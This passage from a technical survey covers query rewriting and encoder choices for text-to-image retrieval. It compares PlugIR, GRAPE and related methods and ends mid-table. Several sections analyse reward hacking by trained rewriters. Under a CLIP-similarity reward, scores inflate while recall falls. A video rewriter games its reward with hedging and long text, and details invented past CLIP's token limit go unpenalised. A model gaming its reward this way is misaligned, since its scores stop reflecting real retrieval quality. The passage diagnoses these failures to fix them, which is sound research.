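An earlier system, PlugIR, asks the user for missing details. In *Interactive Text-to-Image Retrieval with Large Language Models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed why the answers need rewriting. They started with a caption and added up to ten question-and-answer pairs, one at a time. With CLIP, BLIP and BLIP-2, R@10 was highest for the caption alone and fell as the dialogue grew, although every answer described the target image.

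PlugIR has GPT-3.5 turn the dialogue so far into a single caption. To choose the next question, it works from the images that the current caption retrieves:

1. Take the top 1% or so of the gallery and divide it into ten clusters.
2. Caption one distinctive image from each cluster and give the captions to the language model, which proposes questions about how the candidates differ.
3. Discard any question that the dialogue already answers.
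4. Of the rest, ask the one that changes the current similarity scores least when added to the query. A large change is often a sign that the question has nothing to do with the target.

On VisDial, a set of image dialogues, PlugIR's R@10 rose from 71.1% with no questions to a peak of 76.8% after five, then fell to 74.3% after ten. A version of BLIP fine-tuned on dialogues kept improving, from 71.5% to 79.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer Hits@10, which counts a search as successful if the target was in the first ten results after any round. PlugIR scores higher on Hits@10, with 91.5% against BLIP's 86.4%. But they point out that random noise can raise Hits@10, since each new ranking is another chance to succeed. PlugIR's lower R@10 suggests that some of its lead on Hits@10 comes from results that vary more between rounds, which can still help a user who looks at every round.

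The paper's own measure averages the logarithm of the best rank so far. Converted back to a rank, it improves from 2.7 with raw dialogue to 2.4 with rewriting and 2.2 with the full system, so rewriting accounts for just under half of the gain on the log scale. The answers in these tests came from BLIP-2, a captioning model, and people might answer less helpfully.

The PlugIR results also give some support to correcting typing errors before encoding. When Lee and colleagues replaced or deleted characters in the answers, Hits@10 fell by 0.8 points with PlugIR, 2.9 with raw dialogue and 3.4 with the fine-tuned BLIP. However, the language model occasionally drops part of the dialogue when rewriting it.

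### Completing one-word queries

A query such as "a train" has the opposite problem, because thousands of images fit it equally well. Lu, Jenni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Words*, train a small language model to extend such queries, for example to "a train is traveling near some water and houses". The model is trained on captions for the images in the gallery, each labelled with how attractive the image is and how closely the caption matches it. At search time the operator can request "high" on both.

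The test used 80 object names and a gallery of 2.4 million Flickr photographs. Completing the names with a language model tuned on Flickr raised the average aesthetic score of the retrieved images from 4.74 to 5.27 and the relevance score from 0.350 to 0.390. A pretrained model without tuning changed almost nothing on Flickr (4.75 and 0.350) and lowered relevance on COCO from 0.349 to 0.340. The completions also have to suit the gallery. On COCO, the model tuned on Flickr left relevance at about 0.35, while one tuned on COCO captions reached 0.387.

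None of these results measure recall. Relevance here is a similarity score from a CLIP-style model, so a specific sentence can score well without being what the user meant. Someone who types "a chair" may not want "a chair on a stage in a field". Sorting the first ten results for the plain name by aesthetic score is simpler and gives a top image that is almost as attractive, averaging 5.31, though its relevance falls to 0.341. Completion is safest as a list of suggestions that the user can accept or ignore.

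### Describing the target of a composed query

Methods for composed queries differ mainly in how many models they use and when they apply the instruction. CIReVL captions the reference image with one model and edits the caption with another. LDRE generates several captions that cover different aspects of the image, edits them and weights the results. SEIZE also compares the edited captions with the originals. All three methods search with an ordinary text query.

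A captioner that hasn't been given the instruction may leave out the detail the instruction refers to. If the instruction is "the same wheels on a van", the caption "a blue hatchback" is useless because it doesn't describe the wheels. Xu and Leiva (2026), in *Training-Free Pseudo-Fusion for Composed Image Retrieval with Diffusion Models*, avoid this by giving the image and the instruction together to one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which describes the wanted image directly. They also tried generating the wanted image with a diffusion model and searching with the result.

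The table combines their results with those from *Text-oriented Image Query Representation for Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval*, by Rachabathuni, Ciamarra and colleagues. That paper introduces TEOZCIR, which uses no large language model and learns from 32,000 examples to merge BLIP's image and text vectors. All the retrievers are fairly small and similar in size.

| Query used for the search | Retriever | CIRR, R@1 | CIRR, R@10 | FashionIQ, R@10 | CIRCO, precision (mAP@10) |
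|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | ViT-B | 21.8% | 57.4% | 18.7% | 2.7% |
| CIReVL, rerun by Xu and Leiva | CLIP | 21.4% | 60.7% | 16.9% | 10.7% |
| LDRE | CLIP | 25.7% | 69.0% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Description from one model | CLIP | 22.6% | 63.6% | 18.2% | 11.5% |
| Description from one model | OpenCLIP | 34.0% | 77.5% | 28.3% | 17.6% |
| Description from one model | SigLIP 2 | 30.7% | 72.4% | 7.0% | 19.7% |
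| Generated image | OpenCLIP | 3.3% | 41.5% | 12.4% | 3.5% |
| TEOZCIR, trained | BLIP | 39.6% | 80.3% | 34.7% | 15.7% |

With CLIP as the retriever, descriptions from one model do barely better than the instruction alone on CIRR and no better on FashionIQ. They do much better on CIRCO, where the instruction alone rarely identifies the target. The CIRR result fits the audit's finding that most CIRR queries don't require composition, so CIRR is a poor test of caption editing.

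The choice of retriever matters as much as the choice of method. With the same kind of description, CLIP finds 22.6% of CIRR targets and OpenCLIP finds 34.0%. SigLIP 2's 7.0% on FashionIQ is out of line with its other scores. Xu and Leiva attribute this to differences in semantic understanding, but they allowed descriptions of up to 128 tokens and SigLIP 2 accepts only 64, so truncation may also contribute.

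Xu and Leiva's advantage over CIReVL depends on their own rerun of CIReVL. Rachabathuni and colleagues list higher scores for CIReVL with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the editor: 23.9% R@1 on CIRR, 28.3% R@10 on FashionIQ and 15.4% on CIRCO. All three are higher than the scores for the one-model description with CLIP. TEOZCIR leads on CIRR and FashionIQ but trails LDRE and SEIZE on CIRCO (SEIZE scores 19.6%). It also uses a different retriever, a BLIP model already fine-tuned on COCO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving out the language model.

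### Searching with a generated image, and the time each method takes

Xu and Leiva timed their methods on CIRCO's validation queries with OpenCLIP and one A100 GPU. The precision figures are averages over five cutoffs, ranging from the top result to the top 50.

| Query used for the search | Generation time | Total time per query | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | – | 0.48 s | 7.4% |
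| Reference image alone | – | 0.48 s | 3.5% |
| Sum of the two vectors | – | 0.49 s | 6.6% |
| Description (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 0.41 s | 1.70 s | 25.0% |
| Description (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 0.70 s | 3.01 s | 17.1% |
| Image from the instruction (SDXL-Turbo) | 1.25 s | 3.07 s | 7.4% |
| Description, then image (SDXL-Turbo) | 1.69 s | 3.49 s | 7.2% |
| Description, then image (SDXL-InstructPix2Pix) | 4.40 s | 6.33 s | 5.3% |

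Describing the image and then drawing it takes about 3.5 seconds, twice as long as stopping at the description, and cuts precision from 25.0% to 7.2%. The total times are averages over batches of eight and include loading the models and data and scoring the results. They overstate the work in a running service, where the models are already in memory, but a single user could wait longer than the batch average. Generating the description takes 0.41 seconds, which is a better estimate of the time it adds.

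Generated images make poor queries because they contain artefacts that the image encoder picks up, and because CLIP is trained to match images with text, not with other images. A generated image can also stay too close to the original photograph. When Xu and Leiva raised the setting that keeps the generated image faithful to it, retrieval got much worse because the query then resembled the image that the user wanted to change.

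### Adding example images to the text

Sometimes no short description works because the text encoder has not learned the word. "Yak-42" is a complete and correct query for a type of aircraft, and a language model can only guess which visible features would help. *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (Idan, Vexler and colleagues, 2026) adds a few labelled example images instead. Its benchmark, FSIR-BD, has 303 short queries and 38,353 images of city scenes, wildlife and specialist subjects such as aircraft, textures and satellite views.

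Their first method trains 16 extra vectors for each query and places them in front of its words. If $x$ is the similarity between this extended query and an example image, the model's probability of a match is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

where training also sets $a$ and $b$. Training raises $p$ for correct examples and lowers it for near misses, and a further term keeps the query close to its original meaning. The encoders do not change, so the existing index still works. Mean average precision rises from 29.4% to 39.9% with a large CLIP model and from 28.0% to 37.3% with BLIP.

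The gain depends heavily on the number of examples, as the results for BLIP show.

| Reference images | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City scenes | 41.0% | 34.4% | 37.1% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 45.9% |
| Wildlife | 28.2% | 24.9% | 25.9% | 27.3% | 28.8% | 33.0% |
| Specialist subjects | 15.0% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.0% | 22.5% | 32.9% |

One example helps with specialist subjects but makes the other searches worse. City scenes need four examples to break even, and wildlife needs eight.

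The second method needs no training for each query. A vision-language model, Phi-3.5-V, turns the text and an example image into a vector that matches the existing image encoder's. This method gains less, reaching 31.5% with BLIP and 30.3% with CLIP, and the result varies considerably with the example. Idan and colleagues chose the examples by testing them on other labelled images, which an operator with a new query would not have. The first method is therefore better for searches that an operator repeats, such as a city's search for uncovered manholes, where each new result can supply another example.

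## Training the rewriter on the retriever's own rankings

A language model that rewrites queries normally gets no feedback on whether its wording improved the search. GRAPE (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) adds that feedback during training. It searches with several rewrites of the same query, checks where the correct image ranks for each, and trains the model to make the wordings that rank it higher more likely. CLIP and its index stay unchanged.

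### How GRAPE trains the rewriter

The rewriter is Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, except for composed queries, which need the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B. Training requires queries with a known correct image, but nobody has to write reference rewrites. Each query goes through six steps:

1. The rewriter produces eight rewrites. Each should contain some reasoning and then a final query, both inside prescribed tags.
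2. A rewrite in the right format gets a format reward of 1. One in the wrong format gets −1 and skips the search.
3. The frozen CLIP model searches the gallery with each valid rewrite and returns the rank $r$ of the correct image among all $N$ images.
4. The rank determines a second reward, which is 1 for first place and −1 for last place.
5. The two rewards are added, and the total is compared with the totals of the other seven rewrites.
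6. The rewriter's weights change so that rewrites above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely.

The rank reward in step 4 is

$$1-\frac{2(r-1)}{N-1}$$

The comparison in step 5 gives each rewrite $k$ an advantage, $A_k=(R_k-\mu)/\sigma$, where $R_k$ is its total reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update in step 6 increases

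$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k\log\pi(\tilde q_k\mid q)\right]-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $K$ is the number of rewrites and $\pi(\tilde q_k\mid q)$ is the probability that the rewriter turns query $q$ into rewrite $\tilde q_k$. The second term is a penalty for drift. It grows as the rewriter's output moves away from that of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

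This procedure is a form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for training language models. *ELVA* (2026) applies GRPO to multimodal retrieval and explains that comparing answers within a group removes the need for a separate network to estimate how good each one is.

### First place against fifth place

Suppose four valid rewrites put the correct image at ranks 1, 5, 20 and 100 among 1,000 images. Their rank rewards are 1.000, 0.992, 0.962 and 0.802, and their advantages are 0.76, 0.66, 0.29 and −1.70. The update therefore encourages the rewrite that ranks the image fifth almost as strongly as the one that ranks it first.

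This is a poor match for R@1, which counts only first place. Moving from rank 5 to rank 1 turns an R@1 failure into a success but raises the advantage by only 0.10, while moving from rank 100 to rank 20 raises it by 1.99 and changes neither R@1 nor R@10.

The rewrite at rank 100 causes most of this imbalance. In a group with only ranks 1 and 5, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so the reward should separate the top ranks better as training removes the worst rewrites. A malformed rewrite, which gets no rank reward, makes them harder to separate. Adding one to the group of four would give advantages of 0.55, 0.54, 0.52, 0.38 and −2.00, so even the rewrite at rank 100 would become more likely.

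In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the training signal depends on the relative spacing of the ranks as well as their order, which contradicts their statement that only the order matters. Ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 are in the same order as those in the example but give different advantages (1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34). The scale of the reward, including the gallery size, cancels as long as every rewrite has the right format.

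Other methods give more weight to the top of the ranking. *ConvSearch-R1* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a rewriter for conversational text search with a reward that falls from 2 to 1 over the first ten ranks, then from 1 to 0 by rank 100. *BRIDGE* (2026), a rewriter for queries that combine an image with text, uses nDCG as its reward. The table gives the advantages each reward would produce for the four ranks.

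| Rank of the correct image | GRAPE | Zhu and colleagues | nDCG over ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.85 |
| 100 | −1.70 | −1.47 | −0.85 |

nDCG separates first from fifth place most strongly but treats ranks 20 and 100 alike. If all eight rewrites miss the top ten, it gives the rewriter nothing to learn from. Zhu and colleagues found that metrics covering only the first three results often caused this problem, and their own reward did best among those they compared. A reward for first place alone can also be too sparse. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), which reorders recommendations, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.277 with a graded reward and 0.232 with a first-place reward. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did equally well with either.

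GRAPE's linear reward may reduce recall less than the example suggests. With only two rewrites per query, the better one always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their ranks are. On Flickr30k-CN, Zhang and colleagues report an R@1 of 57.1% with two rewrites, 57.3% with four and 58.0% with eight, compared with 52.1% before training. If the weak separation of the top ranks did serious harm, groups of two should do better than groups of eight. However, larger groups also provide more comparisons, which could hide some of the harm. Zhang and colleagues compare their reward only with a similarity reward, so the effect of a top-weighted reward on GRAPE is unknown.

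The linear reward is also harder to use with a very large index. It depends on the share of wrong images that outrank the correct one, so the whole gallery must be scored or the share estimated from a sample. If the correct image ranks 1,000th in a gallery of ten million, a random sample of 1,000 images would include none of the images above it about 90% of the time, and the correct image would appear to rank first. The reward used by Zhu and colleagues needs only the first 100 results.

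### Why a similarity reward inflates scores

A simpler reward, the similarity between the rewrite and the correct image, leads to score inflation. The rewrite becomes more similar to nearly every image, and the correct image ranks no higher.

To see why, let $m$ be the average of the stored image vectors and $d_i$ what remains of image $i$ after subtracting it. The score of image $i$ for a rewrite with embedding $q$ is then

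$$q\cdot z_i=q\cdot m+q\cdot d_i$$

The first term is the same for every image, so only the second affects the ranking. A similarity reward includes both, so the rewriter can increase its reward by moving $q$ towards $m$, which raises every score. Since $q$ has length 1, this also shrinks the part of $q$ that distinguishes one image from another.

In this invented example, the average image vector is (0.8, 0, 0). The specific rewrite, "a baseball player throwing a ball", is at (0.28, 0.96, 0). The generic rewrite, "a real-world environment", is at (0.96, 0.168, 0.224).

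| Image in the gallery | Stored vector | Similarity to the specific rewrite | Similarity to the generic rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball player (correct) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Street market | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Kitchen | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.35 | 0.67 |
| Snowy hill | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Average | | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The generic rewrite has a higher similarity to the correct image than the specific one does, 0.87 against 0.80, but the image falls from first place to second. A similarity reward would therefore favour the generic rewrite, while the rank reward would favour the specific one, by 1 to 0.33.

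Zhang and colleagues observed the same pattern when they trained a rewriter on Flickr30k-CN with similarity as the reward. The average similarity to the correct image rose steadily while R@1 fell, and the rewriter increasingly added words such as "environment" and "image". With the rank reward, recall improved during training.

Researchers training image captioners had run into related problems earlier. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warned that incoherent text might score high on CLIP similarity, and added a reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) described a captioner trained only on CLIP similarity that scored well on it but very badly on other measures.

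Subtracting a rewrite's average similarity to the gallery would also remove the shared term, leaving 0.58 for the specific rewrite and 0.10 for the generic one. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a related reward for a rewriter in a large video search engine. The reward divides the rewrite's relevance to videos that users clicked by its relevance to videos they ignored and to random ones.

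This reward could still be exploited. During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues traced this to hedging, which raised the relevance scores of the clicked videos, and to the lack of a penalty for text cut off at the limit. They trained two rewriters on the same week of data, one with a penalty for length and truncation and one without. The penalty reduced the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens and the share of rewrites cut off at the limit from 82% to 38%. Relevance to the clicked videos rose slightly, from 0.374 to 0.394.

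GRAPE has no length penalty, and errors past CLIP's 77-token limit don't affect its reward. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) changed one part of each caption in a set averaging 150 words. For 43% of the captions, CLIP's score stayed exactly the same because the change came after the limit. A rewriter could likewise invent a detail late in a long rewrite without affecting its rank.

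### Results on five datasets

The table gives R@1 and R@10, in that order. "Untrained" means that the same language model rewrites the queries without GRAPE's training. Plain CLIP has scores only for XM3600 and Wikipedia.

| Dataset | CLIP size | Original query | Untrained | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k-CN | B/32 | – | 49.8 / 84.4 | 53.3 / 87.3 |
| Flickr30k-CN | B/16 | – | 52.1 / 86.0 | 58.0 / 90.0 |
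| Flickr30k-CN | L/14 | – | 57.6 / 89.5 | 62.6 / 92.6 |
| CVLUE | B/32 | – | 10.6 / 38.5 | 13.1 / 44.4 |
| CVLUE | B/16 | – | 12.1 / 42.0 | 14.6 / 48.7 |
| CVLUE | L/14 | – | 13.7 / 43.6 | 15.3 / 48.9 |
| XM3600 | B/32 | 11.4 / 25.5 | 49.5 / 77.8 | 56.0 / 83.1 |
| XM3600 | B/16 | 12.3 / 26.8 | 52.9 / 78.9 | 58.4 / 83.1 |
| XM3600 | L/14 | 14.2 / 29.0 | 51.7 / 78.1 | 58.1 / 82.6 |
| Wikipedia | B/32 | 28.4 / 65.8 | 30.4 / 67.1 | 36.1 / 78.4 |
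| Wikipedia | B/16 | 33.5 / 71.9 | 34.3 / 69.3 | 43.7 / 82.8 |
| Wikipedia | L/14 | 40.4 / 80.2 | 42.0 / 77.6 | 47.8 / 83.5 |
| CIRR | B/32 | – | 29.5 / 70.5 | 34.3 / 77.8 |
| CIRR | B/16 | – | 30.7 / 73.3 | 35.7 / 77.8 |
| CIRR | L/14 | – | 29.7 / 70.1 | 33.2 / 76.3 |
| Average of all five | B/32 | – | 34.0 / 67.7 | 38.6 / 74.2 |
| Average of all five | B/16 | – | 36.4 / 69.9 | 42.1 / 76.5 |
| Average of all five | L/14 | – | 38.9 / 71.9 | 43.4 / 76.8 |

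GRAPE beats untrained rewriting in every comparison. With the largest CLIP model, average R@10 rises from 71.9% with untrained rewriting to 76.8% with GRAPE, which is the 4.9-point gain that Zhang and colleagues report as their headline figure. The gains with the two smaller models are 6.5 and 6.6 points. They also list an average R@10 of 54.6% for the largest model without rewriting, but this covers only two datasets and can't be compared with the five-dataset averages.

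How much the training helps depends on the kind of query. On XM3600, untrained rewriting provides 85% to 93% of GRAPE's total improvement over the original queries, depending on the model and measure. Most of the benefit there comes from simply translating the query into English. On Wikipedia, untrained rewriting provides at most about a quarter of the improvement in R@1, and it lowers R@10 for two of the three CLIP sizes, from 71.9% to 69.3% with B/16 and from 80.2% to 77.6% with L/14.

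The gain on Wikipedia therefore depends on the baseline. With L/14, GRAPE's R@10 is 5.9 points above untrained rewriting but only 3.3 points above the original passage. With 693 queries, the standard error of the 3.3-point difference is about 2 points if the two results are treated as independent. The 7.4-point gain in R@1 over the original passage is more certain.

A larger CLIP model does not always help. L/14 has the highest average with GRAPE, but B/16 does slightly better on XM3600 and CIRR.

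Training GRAPE's rewriter on 10,000 examples provides only about 40% of the R@1 gain from full training on Flickr30k-CN and about 30% on CVLUE. Zhang and colleagues describe GRAPE as data-efficient because the rewriter trained on 10,000 examples reaches 94% of the R@1 of full training on Flickr30k-CN and 88% on CVLUE, but the untrained rewriter already reaches 90% and 83%.

### Shorter rewrites and stronger language models

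CLIP encodes only the start of a Wikipedia passage, so GRAPE might help simply by making the query shorter. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CLIP B/16 by prompting the untrained rewriter to keep its rewrites very short.

| Query | Average length | R@1 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 533 words | 33.5% | 71.9% |
| Untrained rewrite | 91 words | 34.3% | 69.3% |
| Untrained rewrite, told to be short | 36 words | 34.8% | 73.7% |
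| GRAPE | 45 words | 43.7% | 82.8% |

Shortening accounts for about a third of the difference in R@10 between untrained rewriting and GRAPE, but almost none of the difference in R@1. It probably helps partly by avoiding truncation, since a typical 91-word rewrite is too long for CLIP and most 45-word ones should fit. Word choice must explain most of the remaining difference. In one example, untrained rewriting turned a 674-word passage about the film *Mom and Dad* into 79 words, including invented details about its screenings. GRAPE's version was shorter and kept the title and a few concrete terms, such as "prints" and "ads".

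In the next comparison, much larger language models receive the same prompts. PlugIR's entry uses only its rewriting step, without the questions to the user that are central to the full system. The CLIP size appears to be B/16 again, so the table includes the untrained results for that model.

| Rewriter | Flickr30k-CN: R@1 | R@10 | Wikipedia: R@1 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 52.1% | 86.0% | 34.3% | 69.3% |
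| PlugIR, rewriting only | – | – | 33.2% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.2% | 89.0% | 38.4% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.2% | 91.3% | 36.9% | 73.9% |
| GRAPE | 58.7% | 90.1% | 43.7% | 82.8% |

GRAPE scores best on three of the four measures, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores higher on R@10 for Flickr30k-CN, at 91.3% to GRAPE's 90.1%. (Zhang and colleagues do not explain why GRAPE's scores on Flickr30k-CN are slightly higher here than in the main results.) For Chinese captions, switching to either larger model gives more than 60% of GRAPE's gain in R@1 without any training. For Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 gives 44% of the gain in R@1 and 67% in R@10.

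These comparisons may underrate the larger models. The prompts mention CLIP or vector search, but they set no word limit and give no examples of good captions. Adding both would take an operator a few minutes and is worth trying before training a rewriter.

Experiments on text search also support trying a stronger model first. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*, compared rewriters trained on retrieval results with models that were only prompted. The prompted models wrote a short imaginary document to accompany the query. With embedding-based search on eight standard datasets, the average nDCG was 56.0% for the original queries, 57.5% for a trained 7-billion-parameter model, 53.9% for a prompted model of the same size and 56.6% for prompted GPT-4o-mini. On searches for software tools, R@10 was 38.8% for the original queries, 37.8%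 for the trained model and 44.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

The gains from training are small here partly because the search engine could already handle the original queries. A Chinese caption or a 533-word passage is much harder for the original CLIP, so a rewriter has more to fix. Xu and colleagues also compare two ways of changing the query, so their results do not isolate the effect of training.

### The audit of 100 rewrites

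Zhang and colleagues checked rewrites of 100 randomly chosen Flickr30k queries by hand. The untrained model failed on 14% of them, by piling up loosely related concepts, repeating hashtags endlessly or mixing Chinese with English. After training, it failed on 3%, and most of the remaining errors were unnecessary details.

Repairing broken output could therefore explain much of GRAPE's gain on Flickr30k-CN. If a failed rewrite never puts the right image first, the untrained model's R@1 of 52.1% with B/16 means that its valid rewrites succeed 60.6% of the time. Cutting failures from 14% to 3% would then raise R@1 to 58.8% even if the valid rewrites got no better, and GRAPE's measured score is 58.0%. This is an upper estimate, because some failed rewrites must still put the right image in the top ten. Otherwise, every valid rewrite would have to do so for the untrained model to reach its R@10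 of 86.0%.

An operator could catch many such failures with a simple check for repeated text or leftover Chinese, then rerun the model. Zhang and colleagues do not test this alternative.

The GRAPE paper describes the retriever's ranking as a test of whether a rewrite is faithful to the query, because invented details should lower the rank of the correct image. But they do so only if they don't match the image. In one example, GRAPE turns a Chinese query that only implies a baseball player into "baseball player throwing a ball". The guess was right, so the reward was high. The same kind of guess could mislead a user whose gallery contains cricketers. Rewarding correct guesses may teach the rewriter what is common in the training photographs as well as how to word a query for CLIP.

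### Transfer to other data

The main results cannot separate these two kinds of learning, because Zhang and colleagues train GRAPE on one part of each dataset and test it on another part. An operator whose queries resemble none of the five datasets needs to know how well a trained rewriter transfers.

Conversational search offers a rough guide. Zhu and colleagues trained rewriters on one of two datasets and tested them on the other. They measured the mean reciprocal rank over the first three results, which gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The table shows the results for embedding-based search.

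| Rewriter and test set | Untrained | Trained on the other dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Share of the gain that transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TopiOCQA | 12.8% | 36.8% | 50.5% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, QReCC | 19.1% | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, TopiOCQA | 19.2% | 35.2% | 51.4% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, QReCC | 29.3% | 41.5% | 49.7% | 60% |

Between half and three-quarters of the gain transferred. Both datasets involve the same task, so a rewriter trained on Chinese captions might transfer less well to Wikipedia passages.

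GRAPE's small galleries also make its scores higher than they would be on a large collection, and the text shortcuts in CIRR make its gain there hard to interpret.

Results on XM3600 vary widely across its 36 languages, which the average does not show. Zhang and colleagues report strong improvements in English, Chinese and Spanish and smaller ones in languages that the rewriter handles less well. They describe this as a limitation of the method, which depends on the rewriter's ability to translate the query. GRAPE therefore helps least with some of the languages that need it most, although a stronger language model could change that.

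### Encoders missing from the comparison

The main results include no multilingual or long-text encoder, so they do not show whether an operator should train a rewriter or replace the text encoder. An operator has to recompute the whole index only when the image encoder changes, although Zhang and colleagues argue that retraining CLIP requires it. Multilingual-CLIP, for example, could have searched the same index using the XM3600 captions as queries.

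*A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) shows how to make such a comparison for long text. It computes BLIP's image vectors once, keeps them fixed, and trains only the text encoder and its final projection to match them. One could do the same with CLIP and GRAPE's training pairs. Searches would then not require an additional language model, but the text encoder would still need a way to handle passages longer than 77 tokens.

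Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GRAPE cannot find an image whose content CLIP fails to represent, and that the extra model call adds delay. They report no measured times. The rewriter is small, but it writes out its reasoning before the final query, so it generates more text than a plain translation would.

Letting the rewriter read the search results before it rewrites the query again can improve accuracy further, but adds delay. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward as Zhu and colleagues to train a text rewriter that can search up to five times. On TopiOCQA with keyword search, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 34.3% with a single rewrite to 41.4%, while R@10 rose only from 58.9% to 59.6%. The extra searches mainly moved correct passages higher within the top ten. For image search,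 the rewriter would have to be a vision-language model that can process the retrieved images.

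## Choosing between rewriting queries, replacing the text encoder and rebuilding the index

Rewriting a query changes only the text encoder's input. An operator can also replace the text encoder, reorder the results or rebuild the index. These options differ mainly in how much of the gallery the operator has to reprocess.

### What each repair leaves untouched

An index stays valid as long as the image encoder does not change. The table compares the repairs on this basis.

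| Repair | Work on the gallery | Stored vectors | Extra work per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | None | Kept | A language model call |
| Text encoder trained to match the stored vectors | None | Kept | None |
| Adapter for a newer model's queries | None | Kept | A very small network |
| Reranking | None | Kept | A stronger model scores the first results |
| Projection of the stored vectors | A small network processes each vector | Replaced | A very small network |
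| New image encoder | The encoder processes every image | Replaced | None |
| Written descriptions | A vision-language model describes every image | New text index | None |

Retraining CLIP requires recomputing the index only if the training changes the image encoder. Multilingual-CLIP, for example, left the image encoder unchanged and trained a text encoder to reproduce CLIP's text vectors from translated sentences, without any images.

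Keeping the image encoder fixed can also give better results than training it. *NLLB-CLIP* (Visheratin, 2023), produced on a budget of 1,000 US dollars, joins CLIP's image encoder to the text encoder of NLLB (No Language Left Behind), a translation model for about 200 languages. Its training set had 106,246 images with machine-translated captions. Visheratin compared training the whole model, everything except the image encoder, and only the projections, which are the matrices that bring both encoders' outputs to a common size. Training everything except the image encoder worked best for every combination of encoder sizes, and training the whole model worked worst. On XM3600, the best version averaged an R@1 of 43.0% over 36 languages. It scored much higher than the older mSigLIP in Bengali (40.3% against 6.3%) but lower in English (35.6% against 46.2%).

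NLLB-CLIP still needs new image vectors because Visheratin froze the image encoder but trained the projection after it, which changed the final output. An operator who had stored the outputs from before the projection could update each one with a single matrix multiplication, but anyone with only the final vectors would have to re-embed the gallery. An operator can check whether a new model works with an existing index by encoding a hundred gallery images with the new model and comparing the results with the stored vectors. If they match up to rounding error, the operator can keep the index.

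*uCLIP* (Chung, Shin and colleagues, 2025) keeps CLIP's image encoder and a multilingual text encoder fixed, and trains two small projections, with 1.7 million parameters in total, that map their outputs into a new common space. For each English sentence, the method uses CLIP to find similar images and the multilingual encoder to find similar sentences in other languages, then trains the projections to bring those images and sentences closer together. An operator whose index comes from the same CLIP model could apply the image projection to the stored vectors, without needing the images.

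The table gives average R@10 for finding images in Czech, Finnish, Croatian, Hungarian and Romanian.

| Model | Existing CLIP vectors | XM3600 | COCO, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual-CLIP | Kept | 77.5% | 53.5% |
| uCLIP | Projected | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | Replaced | 51.8% | 39.4% |

For image search, Multilingual-CLIP does at least as well as uCLIP and doesn't require rebuilding the index. uCLIP is better at finding captions for images, ranking the right XM3600 caption in the top ten for 71.8% of images, compared with 64.3% for Multilingual-CLIP. But uCLIP's text encoder does not support Bengali, Filipino, Swahili or Telugu, so it cannot help with some of the languages that need it most. Chung and colleagues' comparison of uCLIP with NLLB-CLIP is also doubtful, because they report an R@10 of about 30% for NLLB-CLIP in Czech, while Visheratin reports 70.4% for the version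 of the same size on the same benchmark.

### Searching an old index with a newer model

Sometimes the images are no longer available to re-embed. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (Ricci, Biondi and Pernici, 2026) mentions privacy rules, storage limits and retention policies as reasons. In that case, the operator can translate a newer model's query vectors into the old model's space.

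The simplest translation is a rotation. Encode the same inputs with both models, then find the rotation that brings the new vectors as close as possible to the old ones. Ricci and colleagues found that this often retrieves less accurately than the old model did. They therefore blend the rotated new query $v$ with the old model's query $u$:

$$\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v$$

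Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $\alpha$ sets how far the result moves from the old query towards the new one. The blend usually improves on the rotation, but it requires running both text encoders for every search.

A translation that perfectly imitated the old query would also reproduce the old model's mistakes. *VIBRA* (Yang, Liu and Zhao, 2026) therefore trains mainly on which old image vectors should rank highest for each caption. For text queries, it mixes the result with a second map that imitates the old text vectors. The table gives R@1 for finding Flickr30k images, and the scores are low because the gallery was enlarged.

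| Queries and index | CLIP B/32 to CLIP L/14 | CLIP B/32 to SigLIP 2 | MetaCLIP B/32 to SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
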